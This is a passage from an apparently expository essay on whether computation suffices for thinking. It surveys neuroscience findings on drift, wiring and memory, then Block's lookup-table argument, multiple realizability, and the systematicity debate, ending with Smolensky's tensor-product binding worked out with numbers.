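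This dispute is about how much each neuron computes, so either answer is compatible with the view that brains compute. But it casts doubt on the picture of the brain as a network of very simple units. It also suggests that comparing the number of units in an AI model with the number of neurons in the brain means little. An artificial network may not need complicated units, because several simple ones can do the work of one complicated one. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes how a network with a fixed number of parameters can have more units or more complex ones, and how its performance depends on the balance.

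### Signals outside the wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since the 1980s. This makes it a good place to test whether a wiring diagram is enough to explain a nervous system. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the others with a microscope. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and compared the responses with those predicted by a model built from the wiring.

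The pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly. But its predictions of response size were so poor that guessing the average for every pair would have been more accurate. Randi and colleagues then let the model adjust the strength of each connection and whether it excited or inhibited. The fit improved but remained poor.

Signals in the worm's nervous system don't follow its wiring exactly, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. In mutant worms that lack one of the main mechanisms for releasing these chemicals, signals followed the wiring somewhat more closely. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Some of the signals took less than a second, fast enough to play a part in moment-to-moment activity as well as adjust the worm's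 general state.

The experiment was limited to immobilised worms whose genetic modifications made them less active than ordinary worms. The model's assumptions about timing may be wrong, though that can't be the whole explanation, since many directly wired pairs of neurons showed no response. Drifting chemicals may also matter more in an animal this small than in a mammal.

In the fly's visual system, by contrast, the wiring and a good guess about the circuit's task were enough to predict much of what the cells do. Models of the worm are also improving. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) presents a better model of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling.

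A chemical that spreads through the brain can be part of a computation, just as a wire can, and a programmer can easily add a quantity that many units respond to at once. The finding in the worm is evidence against treating the wiring diagram as if it were the program. To copy a mind by scanning a brain, someone would therefore need to know how the cells are connected and which chemicals each one releases and responds to. A language model isn't a copy of anyone's wiring, so the finding is little evidence about whether one could think.

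### Representations that move

Laura Driscoll and colleagues trained mice to run down a virtual corridor and turn left or right at the end. Particular neurons in the parietal cortex fired at particular places along the way. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* and report that 60% of the neurons with a strong preference for a place had changed it within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days. Neuroscientists call these changes representational drift. The mice went on performing the task as before.

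Neurons' responses to the same stimulus can change greatly within weeks. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) tracked neurons in the part of the mouse cortex thought to identify smells. Over 32 days, fewer than 3% of the neurons kept stable responses to a set of smells. A classifier trained on activity just after the first sniff identified the smell 74% of the time on the first day but only 33% of the time after 32 days, when guessing would give 25%. Mice that had learned to flee from a smell paired with an electric shock kept fleeing from it, even though their neural responses to it changed as fast as their responses to other smells.

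The activity inside a network can change while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a signal passes through two connections, the first multiplying it by 2 and the second by 3. If the first weight slowly rises to 3 and the second falls to 2, the chain still multiplies by 6, but an input of 1 now produces an activity of 3 in the middle instead of 2. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works out the mathematics for artificial networks with many units and layers that multiply signals in this way. Their inner activity can change greatly without any change in the function they compute, and a probe trained on the earlier activity soon fails.

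The second weight has to change in step with the first, however, so a brain with drifting representations needs some way to adjust its weights. Rule and colleagues found that a single fixed set of weights could recover a mouse's position, speed and direction over many days, but less accurately than weights refitted each day. Changing the weights by roughly 12–25% between sessions restored most of the lost accuracy. They also showed that a simple learning rule could track the drift, provided that each connection received a signal about the latest error.

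Drift in neural activity bears on whether the brain implements any computation at all. Searle's wall seemed to run a word processor only because someone outside it could keep reassigning the labels. If only an experimenter with a newly trained probe could identify a smell from activity in a mouse's cortex, the case that the cortex computes would be about as weak as the case for the wall. The case is stronger if other neurons in the same brain follow the drift and keep using the information. Rule and colleagues' calculation makes this plausible but does not show that it happens.

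Recent experiments suggest that drift is not just random decay. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, inhibited one group of cells in the mouse hippocampus and found much less drift in a region that depends on them. They also found that drift occurred mostly around transitions between episodes. Some apparent drift may instead come from changes in how animals take in the same scene, according to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026).

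*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) describes earlier evidence that drift within a region can resemble a rotation, in which every pattern changes but the relations among the patterns stay the same. That would make the drift easier for other regions to follow. But Schoonover and colleagues looked for stable relations among the responses to the smells they tested and found that those relations changed too.

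Representations in artificial networks also drift during training. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked the neurons that a model used for particular programming constructs. Only 14% of the neurons in an earlier set were still in the final set, yet a probe could detect the constructs at each of three stages with a typical accuracy above 99%. This kind of drift stops once training ends and the weights are fixed.

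Drift is a serious problem for any theory that assigns each concept its own permanent cells. It is less of a problem for a theory that identifies a representation by what it does, because different cells can do the same job at different times.

### Where memories are stored

Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores lasting memories by changing the strength of the connections between neurons. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King argue that neurons must also have a kind of memory that they can write to and read from, perhaps in molecules inside the cell. A desert ant looking for food, for example, wanders in all directions and then walks straight home. To do this, it must keep a running record of its position, which means storing a value, retrieving it and combining it with new information. Gallistel and King think that connection strength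 is poorly suited to storing such a value, because many different histories can leave a connection equally strong, so its strength can't show which one occurred.

An experiment on single cells gave the idea some support. Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum's cortex, fire continuously. If a signal regularly comes a fixed interval before a puff of air to the eye, these cells learn to pause at the right moment, which helps to produce a well-timed blink. The usual explanation is that the signal sets off a changing pattern of activity in other neurons, and the Purkinje cell learns which part of the pattern coincides with the puff. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues bypassed that pattern in ferrets by directly stimulating the fibres that lead into the Purkinje cell. The cell still learned to time its pause to match the training interval. The researchers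 concluded that the cell itself stores the interval.

The experiment is strong evidence against one account of timing, but it is far from establishing a general theory of memory. It didn't identify the molecule involved, and a cell that can store an interval of a fraction of a second might be no use for storing the location of a nest.

Brains can also hold a value in ongoing activity, as the fly's compass does with direction, although activity alone is unlikely to preserve a memory for years. Language models show that connection strengths can do more than Gallistel and King's argument suggests. A trained model can name the capital of Australia even though training only adjusted its weights, so many weights together can evidently store something that no single weight could.

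Both sides in this dispute accept that the brain computes. Gallistel and King start from the classical version of the theory, on which thinking requires symbols that a system can store and retrieve, and infer that neuroscience has missed the mechanism that does this. Their opponents could instead treat the lack of evidence for such a mechanism as a reason to reject the classical version. Neither view creates a difficulty for silicon systems. An ordinary computer has exactly the read-and-write memory that Gallistel and King want, and a language model in use keeps the results of its earlier processing and draws on them for each new token. If Gallistel and King are right, the difficulty is again for people who want to copy a brain, since a map of the brain's connections would leave out most of what the person remembers.

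### Neuroscience on a microchip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether more data would close all these gaps by applying standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand completely. The system was the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The study used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

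"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. The researchers disabled its transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for just one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but they weren't specialized for it. Each does a small general-purpose job, such as helping to add two binary digits, that happened to be essential for that game and not for the others.

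Recordings of the chip's activity were no more helpful. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to certain sights, but Jonas and Kording knew those transistors didn't directly set the brightness. Averaging activity over parts of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections but missed an obvious one. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns, picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. None of these analyses came close to the explanation an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

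Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the test was harsh in some ways. They recorded only the start of each game, and they couldn't give the chip simple tasks that would have isolated one operation. A brain also differs from a chip in many respects. Still, the chip computes and the methods did not reveal how, so sceptics can't cite a similar failure in the brain as evidence that the brain doesn't compute.

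The same result also makes some apparent successes less impressive, because a neuron that responds to a feature, or an injury that abolishes an ability, is weak evidence about the algorithm. Jonas and Kording suggest that testing would be fairly easy for anyone who already had the right structure in mind. The work on the fly's compass is an example, since theorists had already proposed the ring attractor. Researchers who study language models can make the same mistakes with their probes, but unlike neuroscientists, they can change anything in the network and run it again.

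### Codes and simplifications

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that researchers too readily say that neurons "encode" features of the world. Suppose a neuron fires faster when a line on a screen is nearly vertical, and also when the line has more contrast. An experimenter who keeps the contrast constant can work out the angle from the firing rate, but the rest of the brain can't rely on the contrast staying constant. The experimenter has found a correlation that someone who knows the experimental conditions can use. Brette adds that talk of codes diverts attention from the effects a neuron's spikes have on other cells.

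*Wider Than the Sky* (2025) bases a related criticism on the sense of smell. The olfactory cortex lacks the orderly maps of the outside world that researchers have found for vision and hearing. Its connections look almost random, and its responses seem better suited to adapting to changing conditions than to maintaining a fixed correspondence with the world.

One reply to Brette is that other neurons respond to the contrast, and a large enough group can distinguish a clear tilted line from a faint vertical one. That explains how the information could be available, but not whether the brain uses it. A better reply is to accept his standard that the brain must use the information, and look for cases that meet it. The fly's heading signal meets it, since other circuits use the signal to steer, but many reported "codes" have not passed any such test. His criticism therefore challenges the semantic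 account of computation, which requires representations, much more than Piccinini's mechanistic account, which doesn't. The same standard applies to silicon systems, so being able to read a fact off a model's activity isn't enough to show that the model represents it.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts that computational models of the brain are useful but questions what their usefulness proves. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that neuroscientists describe the brain as a computer because living tissue is too complicated to study without drastic simplification. A model that ignores most of a neuron's chemistry may predict its firing well in a controlled experiment. But because the model excludes that chemistry from the start, its success can't show that the chemistry is irrelevant to the mind.

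A defender can reply that simplified descriptions are often true. A calculator really is adding, even though that description leaves out nearly everything about its electrons. A model that correctly predicts the effects of interfering with a circuit, as in the fly, has described a real causal pattern. Chirimuuta's argument is a bigger problem for computational sufficiency. If K is a simplified description of human thinking, a machine that satisfies K shares with us only the features K includes. The model's success can't establish whether those features include everything that makes a process thinking.

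### Dynamics, bodies and metabolism

Steam engines once used a centrifugal governor to keep a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and as it speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, slowing it down. In *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasts this with a computational governor that would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The centrifugal governor goes through no such steps. Its arm angle and the engine's speed continuously affect each other, and are described by the mathematics of change over time. Van Gelder suggests that thinking might work in a similar way.

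Van Gelder's governor example is effective against the view that all intelligent control requires a sequence of operations on symbols, but less effective against computation in the broad sense. The fly's compass is also a dynamical system, yet it stores and updates an angle. Even the angle of the governor's arms arguably represents the engine's speed, since it varies with the speed and controls the valve. If van Gelder were right about thought, a silicon system would need parts that influence one another at the right moments. A suitable robot might have such parts, but a language model would be a poor candidate because it processes text one token at a time and can wait indefinitely between tokens.

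Advocates of embodied approaches argue that much of what we attribute to the brain depends on the body and its surroundings. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land. Running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate will bring the fielder to the right place. The brain still has to detect changes in the ball's apparent motion and correct for them, which looks like a simpler computation. If the brain computes but depends on the body in this way, a machine that thinks as we do might need sensors, limbs or some substitute for them.

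More radical critics hold that a mind must belong to a living thing. Colombo cites *The Embodied Mind*, by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, as a source for the charge that the computational theory is fundamentally the wrong approach to the minds of organisms. In this tradition, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a kind of perspective because sugar matters to its survival, while a computer has nothing at stake in what it processes. On this view, a robot with cameras and arms would also have nothing at stake unless it had to maintain itself. But the critics need an argument that having something at stake is part of what thinking is. It may instead be why thinking evolved, in which case a system that had the right processes but no need to survive could still think.

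Metabolism, the chemistry by which living things obtain and use energy, raises similar questions at a smaller scale. Colombo notes that the brain uses far less energy than any artificial computer for what it achieves, which has led some philosophers to ask whether processes that seem merely to keep neurons alive also contribute to computation. Philipp Haueis and David Colaço argued in 2025 that models of cognition should account for metabolism. It is hard to dispute a modest version of this claim, that because neurons use a lot of energy to fire, a limited energy supply may explain why the brain uses one algorithm and not another. A silicon system with a different energy supply could still use the brain's algorithm, or one that uses more energy.

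Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a stronger position that they call "biological computationalism". They agree that the brain computes but argue that it does so differently from present computers. Engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the details of the transistors. In a brain, they say, processes at every scale, from the movement of charged particles to activity across the whole cortex, shape one another, partly because this saves energy. Brains also combine separate events such as spikes with continuously varying voltages and chemical concentrations. On their view, no one can separate the algorithm from the tissue and run it elsewhere. They conclude that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, though hardware with the right physical dynamics might be.

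Their conclusion concerns consciousness, so a system could fail their test and still reason. The claim that no algorithm can be separated from the tissue can also be partly tested by experiment. Beniaguev and colleagues' network reproduced the firing of a simulated neuron to the millisecond without using the equations for voltages and ion channels that generated it. In that case, the cell's output could be separated from how the cell produced it. But the original neuron was a computer model with no metabolism. A harder test would replace a real neuron in a working circuit with an artificial one and check whether the rest of the circuit worked as before, both over a few seconds and over weeks of learning and drift.

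## How similar two computations must be for both to be thinking

Suppose an artificial neuron fires exactly when the original would have fired but has none of its chemistry. It does the same thing as the original if only firing counts, but not if the chemistry counts too. Premise 2 holds that whatever carries out K thinks, but it doesn't specify how much detail K contains, which is known as the problem of grain. The finer K is, meaning the more detail it specifies, the fewer systems carry it out.

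### A table of every conversation

The coarsest K specifies only which outputs follow which inputs. Even this is too strict, because no two people would answer every question in the same words. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, considers a looser standard that requires only sensible replies to whatever anyone types for, say, an hour. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than others.

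Block's counterexample is a machine that meets the standard by looking up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When a judge types a first remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line, and so on.

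The table would be far too big to build. With an alphabet of 30 characters, the number of possible strings 1,000 characters long is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷,

while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, but the judge may type gibberish, and the machine has to respond sensibly to that too. A more economical table would store just one reply to each thing the judge might have typed so far. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, this still takes more than 10⁷³⁸ entries, and an hour's conversation is longer than that.

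Block holds that a machine that looks up its replies in a table has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its table, because it only matches strings, so his case doesn't rest on where the replies came from. He thinks the machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which he admits he can't define but suggests may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

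*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block had already considered two possible faults in the machine's behaviour: an old lookup table contains nothing about this week's news, and any table runs out when its time limit is up. He replied that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still think, and that people can't go on talking for ever either.

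### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Block's lookup table proves only a limited point because no such table can exist in the actual world. On their reading, Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his conversation test thinks. Block replies that he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and that one conceivable exception is enough to refute such a claim.

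Both sides can be right. Hours of sensible conversation may be excellent evidence of thought because no lookup table could physically produce them. But then the evidence is good because of the kind of processing a physically possible system would need, so K ought to include something about that processing. One could amend the standard to require sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

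McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the lookup table would be stupid. If a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to converse for an hour, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table, without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the program, and argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should also credit the table with them. He adds that a computer running for an hour passes through finitely many states and almost certainly never repeats one, so a diagram of everything it might do is a branching tree, as is a diagram of the table.

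The two diagrams match only if each state of the program is treated as a single unit. Suppose the judge says early on that his name is Pradeep. The program can store the name in one place and look it up when needed, so changing the stored name would change every later greeting. The table has a separate entry for each point in each conversation at which the name might come up, and changing one entry leaves the others as they were. Chalmers requires that a system's parts, and not just its total states, interact in the right way, so his requirement distinguishes the program from the table. McDermott shows that the table need not reflect any programmer's intelligence, but Block can still object that it only matches strings, which was the stronger part of his case.

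Language models are not tables of this kind. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) note that the models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, far too little to store 10⁷³⁸ entries. Millière and Buckner also describe a subtler worry, that a model may succeed only on cases close enough to ones it has memorised. Sceptics support this with examples in which a superficial change of wording makes a model fail. This worry is about which algorithm the model has learned, so it remains even if the model is not a giant table.

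### Down to the neuron and its chemistry

At the other extreme, K might include everything that neurons do. The classic reason for leaving most of this out is multiple realizability. Putnam, who proposed that pain is a functional state, objected to the rival view that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. On that view, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical-chemical state when they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. The same would have to hold for every other mental state, so a single exception would refute the view. For example, hunger might take one physical form in an octopus and another in a mammal. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there was such an exception.

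According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that Putnam's followers make this comparison at two different levels of detail, describing mental states coarsely and brains finely. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food and stop when it is full, then octopuses and people share it, but their brains may also be alike when described that coarsely. A description detailed enough to distinguish their brains will probably also distinguish their kinds of hunger.

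Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed the most thorough criticism in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They argue that two systems realise the same function differently only if they do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one fail this test, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. Camera-like eyes and the compound eyes of insects pass it. Polger and Shapiro reject a famous example from an experiment on ferrets, in which researchers redirected the nerves from the animals' eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets, so the rewired tissue wasn't doing quite the same job. Polger and Shapiro accept that some cases are genuine, but think they are too rare to support functionalism.

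Kenneth Aizawa answers that differences can cancel out, as they did when the previous section's chain of two connections kept multiplying by 6 while its weights changed. He argues that the sciences contain many such cases.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, also challenges Putnam's bet, arguing that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. A valve lifter has one simple job, but brain cells do many jobs at once, often using the same materials for several of them. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide spreads signals through the surrounding tissue. Astrocytes, which are star-shaped cells other than neurons, help to regulate connections, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour. A substitute would have to do all this at the right speed and keep changing itself with experience,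 as the original does. Cao gives the example of a green brain. A brain's colour has no function, yet there may be no collection of green materials that could do everything a brain does. If so, a green duplicate is impossible, even though being green is no obstacle in itself.

How much this matters for AI depends on how many of those jobs belong in K. Cao's doubts concern the whole range of a normal creature's mental states, and Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow capacities under restricted conditions. Colombo thinks the computational theory entails multiple realizability, so he takes doubts about multiple realizability to count against the theory. But a supporter of the theory could accept everything Cao says and conclude that K is a computation only living tissue can perform. Premise 1 would then be true, but premise 3 would be false of every silicon system.

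However, K has to be coarse enough to cover everyone who thinks, because Premise 1 is about human thinking in general. If K included the exact wiring of one person's brain, nobody else would carry it out, and because of representational drift, even that person might not a month later. In brain-imaging studies, people also sometimes use different brain areas for the same task, as the philosopher Carrie Figdor has stressed in defence of multiple realizability.

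More detail would not satisfy every critic either. Block imagines a computer that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body. He suggests that the computer would be working out trajectories and not doing philosophy, but admits he hasn't fully argued for this.

### Two ways to multiply

Between matching outputs and matching neurons lies sameness of algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels. Take 13 × 24. In long multiplication, a pupil works out 24 × 3 = 72 and 24 × 10 = 240, then adds them to get 312. An older method uses only halving, doubling and adding. The pupil repeatedly halves 13, ignoring remainders, and doubles 24 the same number of times. She then adds up the doubled numbers that stand beside an odd number:

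| Halve | Double | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 48 | nothing |
| 3 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 192 | 192 |
| | Total | 312 |

Long multiplication and the halving method give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, but they have different intermediate results and go wrong in different ways. A pupil who thinks that 3 × 4 is 14 will make a mistake in any long multiplication that needs that product, while the halving method never uses it. A pupil using either method is plainly multiplying. Language models have their own ways of adding numbers, which a later section describes, and a different method is not by itself a reason to deny that they add.

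Block takes the same attitude to thinking. He imagines Martians whose conversation, films and scientific papers are as good as ours. In his example, psychologists discover that one species draws inferences directly from sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit. He considers it crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians don't think. His view therefore implies that the table doesn't think, without requiring a thinker to use the human algorithm. But it doesn't supply the K that premise 2 requires, because he describes a process that is insufficient for thinking without identifying a sufficient one. He doubts that a single kind of processing underlies all intelligent behaviour.

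Even a K that matched the human algorithm exactly would not be chauvinist, since K is only supposed to be sufficient for thinking. But then the argument from the computational theory wouldn't apply to the Martians or to most AI systems. A supporter could extend the argument to more systems by letting K cover a family of similar algorithms.

It is hard to say where such a family ends. Even the two ways of multiplying can count as one method. The halving column picks out the powers of two that add up to 13, which are 1, 4 and 8, and the doubling column gives 24 times each of them. Long multiplication splits 13 into 3 and 10 instead. Both methods split one number according to its digits, in base two or base ten, then multiply the other number by each part and add the results. Computer scientists have no agreed rule for whether they are two algorithms or two versions of one.

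The difference between an algorithm and a table is also a matter of degree. Long multiplication relies on a small memorised table, the 100 products of single digits. Someone with a better memory could learn the 10,000 products of numbers up to 99 and work with two digits at a time, which would take fewer steps. For ten-digit numbers, enlarging the table would eventually produce one with about 10²⁰ products, which would leave nothing to calculate. At some point recall replaces calculation, but no particular enlargement of the table seems to be that point. Block's machine is at the far end of such a series, so he can be right about it even if no sharp line excludes it from thinking.

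### Who decides which differences matter?

K has to be coarse enough to include all human thinkers and, if Block is right, fine enough to exclude his table. That leaves a wide range of choices, with very different results for AI:

| What K specifies | Block's table | A present language model | A simulation of every neuron's firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible replies in a short conversation | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
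| A family of reasoning algorithms | Fails | Depends on what it has learned | Qualifies |
| How neurons make one another fire | Fails | Fails | Qualifies |
| Chemical processes found only in living cells | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first row now applies to real systems, since Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test. But anyone who counts language models as thinking on that basis must also count the lookup table. The last row excludes all silicon systems.

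The computational theory of mind would be true if human thinking were computation at any of the levels of detail in these rows, so it doesn't settle which row is right. Putnam noticed that a single system realises many automata at once, and he required only that a creature capable of pain have a description "of a certain kind". He left it to psychology to find out which kind, by looking for laws that hold across species.

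Psychological laws support comparing computations at a fairly coarse grain. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of an American who sees a car crash, rushes to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. He will almost certainly dial 1 next. This prediction holds however he learned the emergency number and whichever neurons are involved, and someone who studied only his neurons and muscles would miss it. But it would also hold for a robot controlled by an enormous lookup table, so the best description for predicting behaviour can still leave out something that thinking requires.

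Polger and Shapiro judge similarity by the classifications that scientists use. Their critics Danny Booth and Mark Couch reply that scientists often disagree about these classifications, and Booth adds that many scientists regard classifying mental states as a job for philosophers. Polger and Shapiro answer that scientific classifications are evidence of real distinctions and, like all evidence, fallible. Their approach is reasonable for comparing one ferret with another, but it gives less guidance about AI systems, because psychologists developed their categories for people and animals.

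Block suggests that "intelligence" might work like the name of a natural substance. People used the word "gold" long before chemists discovered what all samples of gold have in common, and "intelligence" may likewise refer to whatever kind of processing goes on in us. But human thinking belongs to many kinds at once. It is something that primates do, something that networks of neurons do, and perhaps something that any good reasoner does. To find the right kind, researchers would have to compare a range of thinkers, and they would first have to decide whether that range includes AI systems, which is the question they are trying to answer.

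Choosing K is easier for a single capacity than for thinking as a whole. Someone can multiply in base two or base ten, provided that the answer comes from the two numbers by steps that would also work for other numbers. For reasoning, K has to include how each step depends on earlier ones but can leave out the neurons' chemistry. This excludes the table, which has no intermediate steps, and includes Block's Martians. The standard comes from what people mean by "reasoning", not from the computational theory. Pain might need a much finer K, and so might understanding grief, if understanding it requires having felt it.

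Cao warns against inferring that problem-solving itself is possible in many materials just because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it, writes it or displays it on a screen. That shows only that the result can take many forms. Finding out whether two systems reached it by the same process, at whatever level of detail matters, requires examining both systems.

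## Structured thought in symbol systems and neural networks

The classical version of the computational theory holds that K is the rule-governed manipulation of structured symbols. If that is right, premise 3 looks doubtful for a language model, because nobody put symbols for John or for loving into its weights. The model may still have learned something equivalent during training. People debated whether a network could do this long before language models existed, and the debate still mostly follows the terms Fodor and Pylyshyn set in 1988 when they defended the classical view.

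### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from the systematicity of language. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought is systematic too. They deny that there are "punctate" minds, able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and nothing else. They are prepared to bet that the same goes for animals, so that an animal able to learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

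The classical explanation, as with Fodor's inner sentences, is that related thoughts are built from the same symbols. This assumes compositionality, the principle that a symbol makes about the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. (Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kick the bucket".) Shared symbols also explain patterns of inference. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time.

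A network might instead have one unit for John-as-lover and another for John-as-loved. Nothing in its design would connect the two, so a network could easily have one and lack the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a network with both, but they object that connectionism permits minds with such gaps as readily as systematic ones, and so can't explain why all the minds we know of are systematic. A network could also run a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do, but then the symbols would explain the systematicity and the network would merely implement the classical theory.

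The second horn counts against connectionism as a rival theory of the mind, but it supports premise 3. If K is the manipulation of structured symbols, a network that merely implements the right symbol system still carries out K. A classicist who wants to say that a language model thinks should therefore hope that the model implements such a system.

The argument for the dilemma also falls short of a proof. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that a symbol system can have gaps in its systematicity if it includes a rule that a certain name may appear only in first place. They answer that such a rule is an extra complication, whereas a network needs extra machinery to avoid gaps. So the classical theory's advantage is that it achieves systematicity with less added machinery.

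### Who loves whom, in four numbers

The connectionist Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity needs explaining, and proposed some machinery. The method in Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gives one list of numbers, or vector, to each "filler" (here John and Mary) and another to each "role" (here lover and loved). For example:

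- John = (3, 1) and Mary = (1, 2)
- lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1)

The numbers are arbitrary, except that the two roles are orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply their matching entries and add the results we get zero: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role, which gives four products. This is called a tensor product, written ⊗. To represent the whole thought, the network adds the bindings together:

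John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved.

Four units can hold the result:

| Unit | John ⊗ lover | Mary ⊗ loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st filler number × 1st role number | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1st filler number × 2nd role number | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2nd filler number × 1st role number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2nd filler number × 2nd role number | 1 | −2 | −1 |

"John loves Mary" is therefore the pattern 4, 2, 3, −1. (The example takes the verb for granted, since vectors of length two leave room for only two independent roles.)

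To recover the lover, the network multiplies each pair in the pattern by the lover vector, (1, 1). The first pair gives 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 6 and the second gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2. Dividing by 2, the lover vector's product with itself, gives (3, 1), the vector for John. Multiplying by the loved vector, (1, −1), gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and half of (2, 4) is (1, 2), the vector for Mary. The other person's vector cancels each time because the role vectors are orthogonal.

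"Mary loves John" is encoded as (4, −2, 3, 1). If the network had added the two people's vectors without roles, "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" would both have been (4, 3), with no record of who loves whom.

None of the four units stands for John or for the role of lover. But the pattern has a structure that a network can use without separating the pattern into its parts. Changing the sign of the second and fourth numbers turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and with these role vectors the same change would work for any other couple. Smolensky's scheme also allows similar roles to have similar vectors, and when a structure has too many parts, the representation gradually becomes less accurate instead of suddenly running out of space.

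Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a classical inner sentence physically contains its parts, which is how the parts can have effects. John's vector, (3, 1), doesn't appear in (4, 2, 3, −1), so in their view it can't cause anything. This seems too strict, because if we replace John with somebody whose vector is (5, 1), the pattern becomes (6, 4, 3, −1), and a circuit that reads out the lover will return the new person. The same kind of dependence separated real implementations from Putnam's rock. Aydede argues in *Language of Thought* that whether the parts sit side by side is a detail of implementation, and that successful models of Smolensky's type would be a new kind of language of thought.

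Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that nothing requires a network to represent things this way. A designer can build in tensor products, but a language model gets its weights from training. Only experiments can settle whether training produces reliable binding.

### Training a network to be systematic

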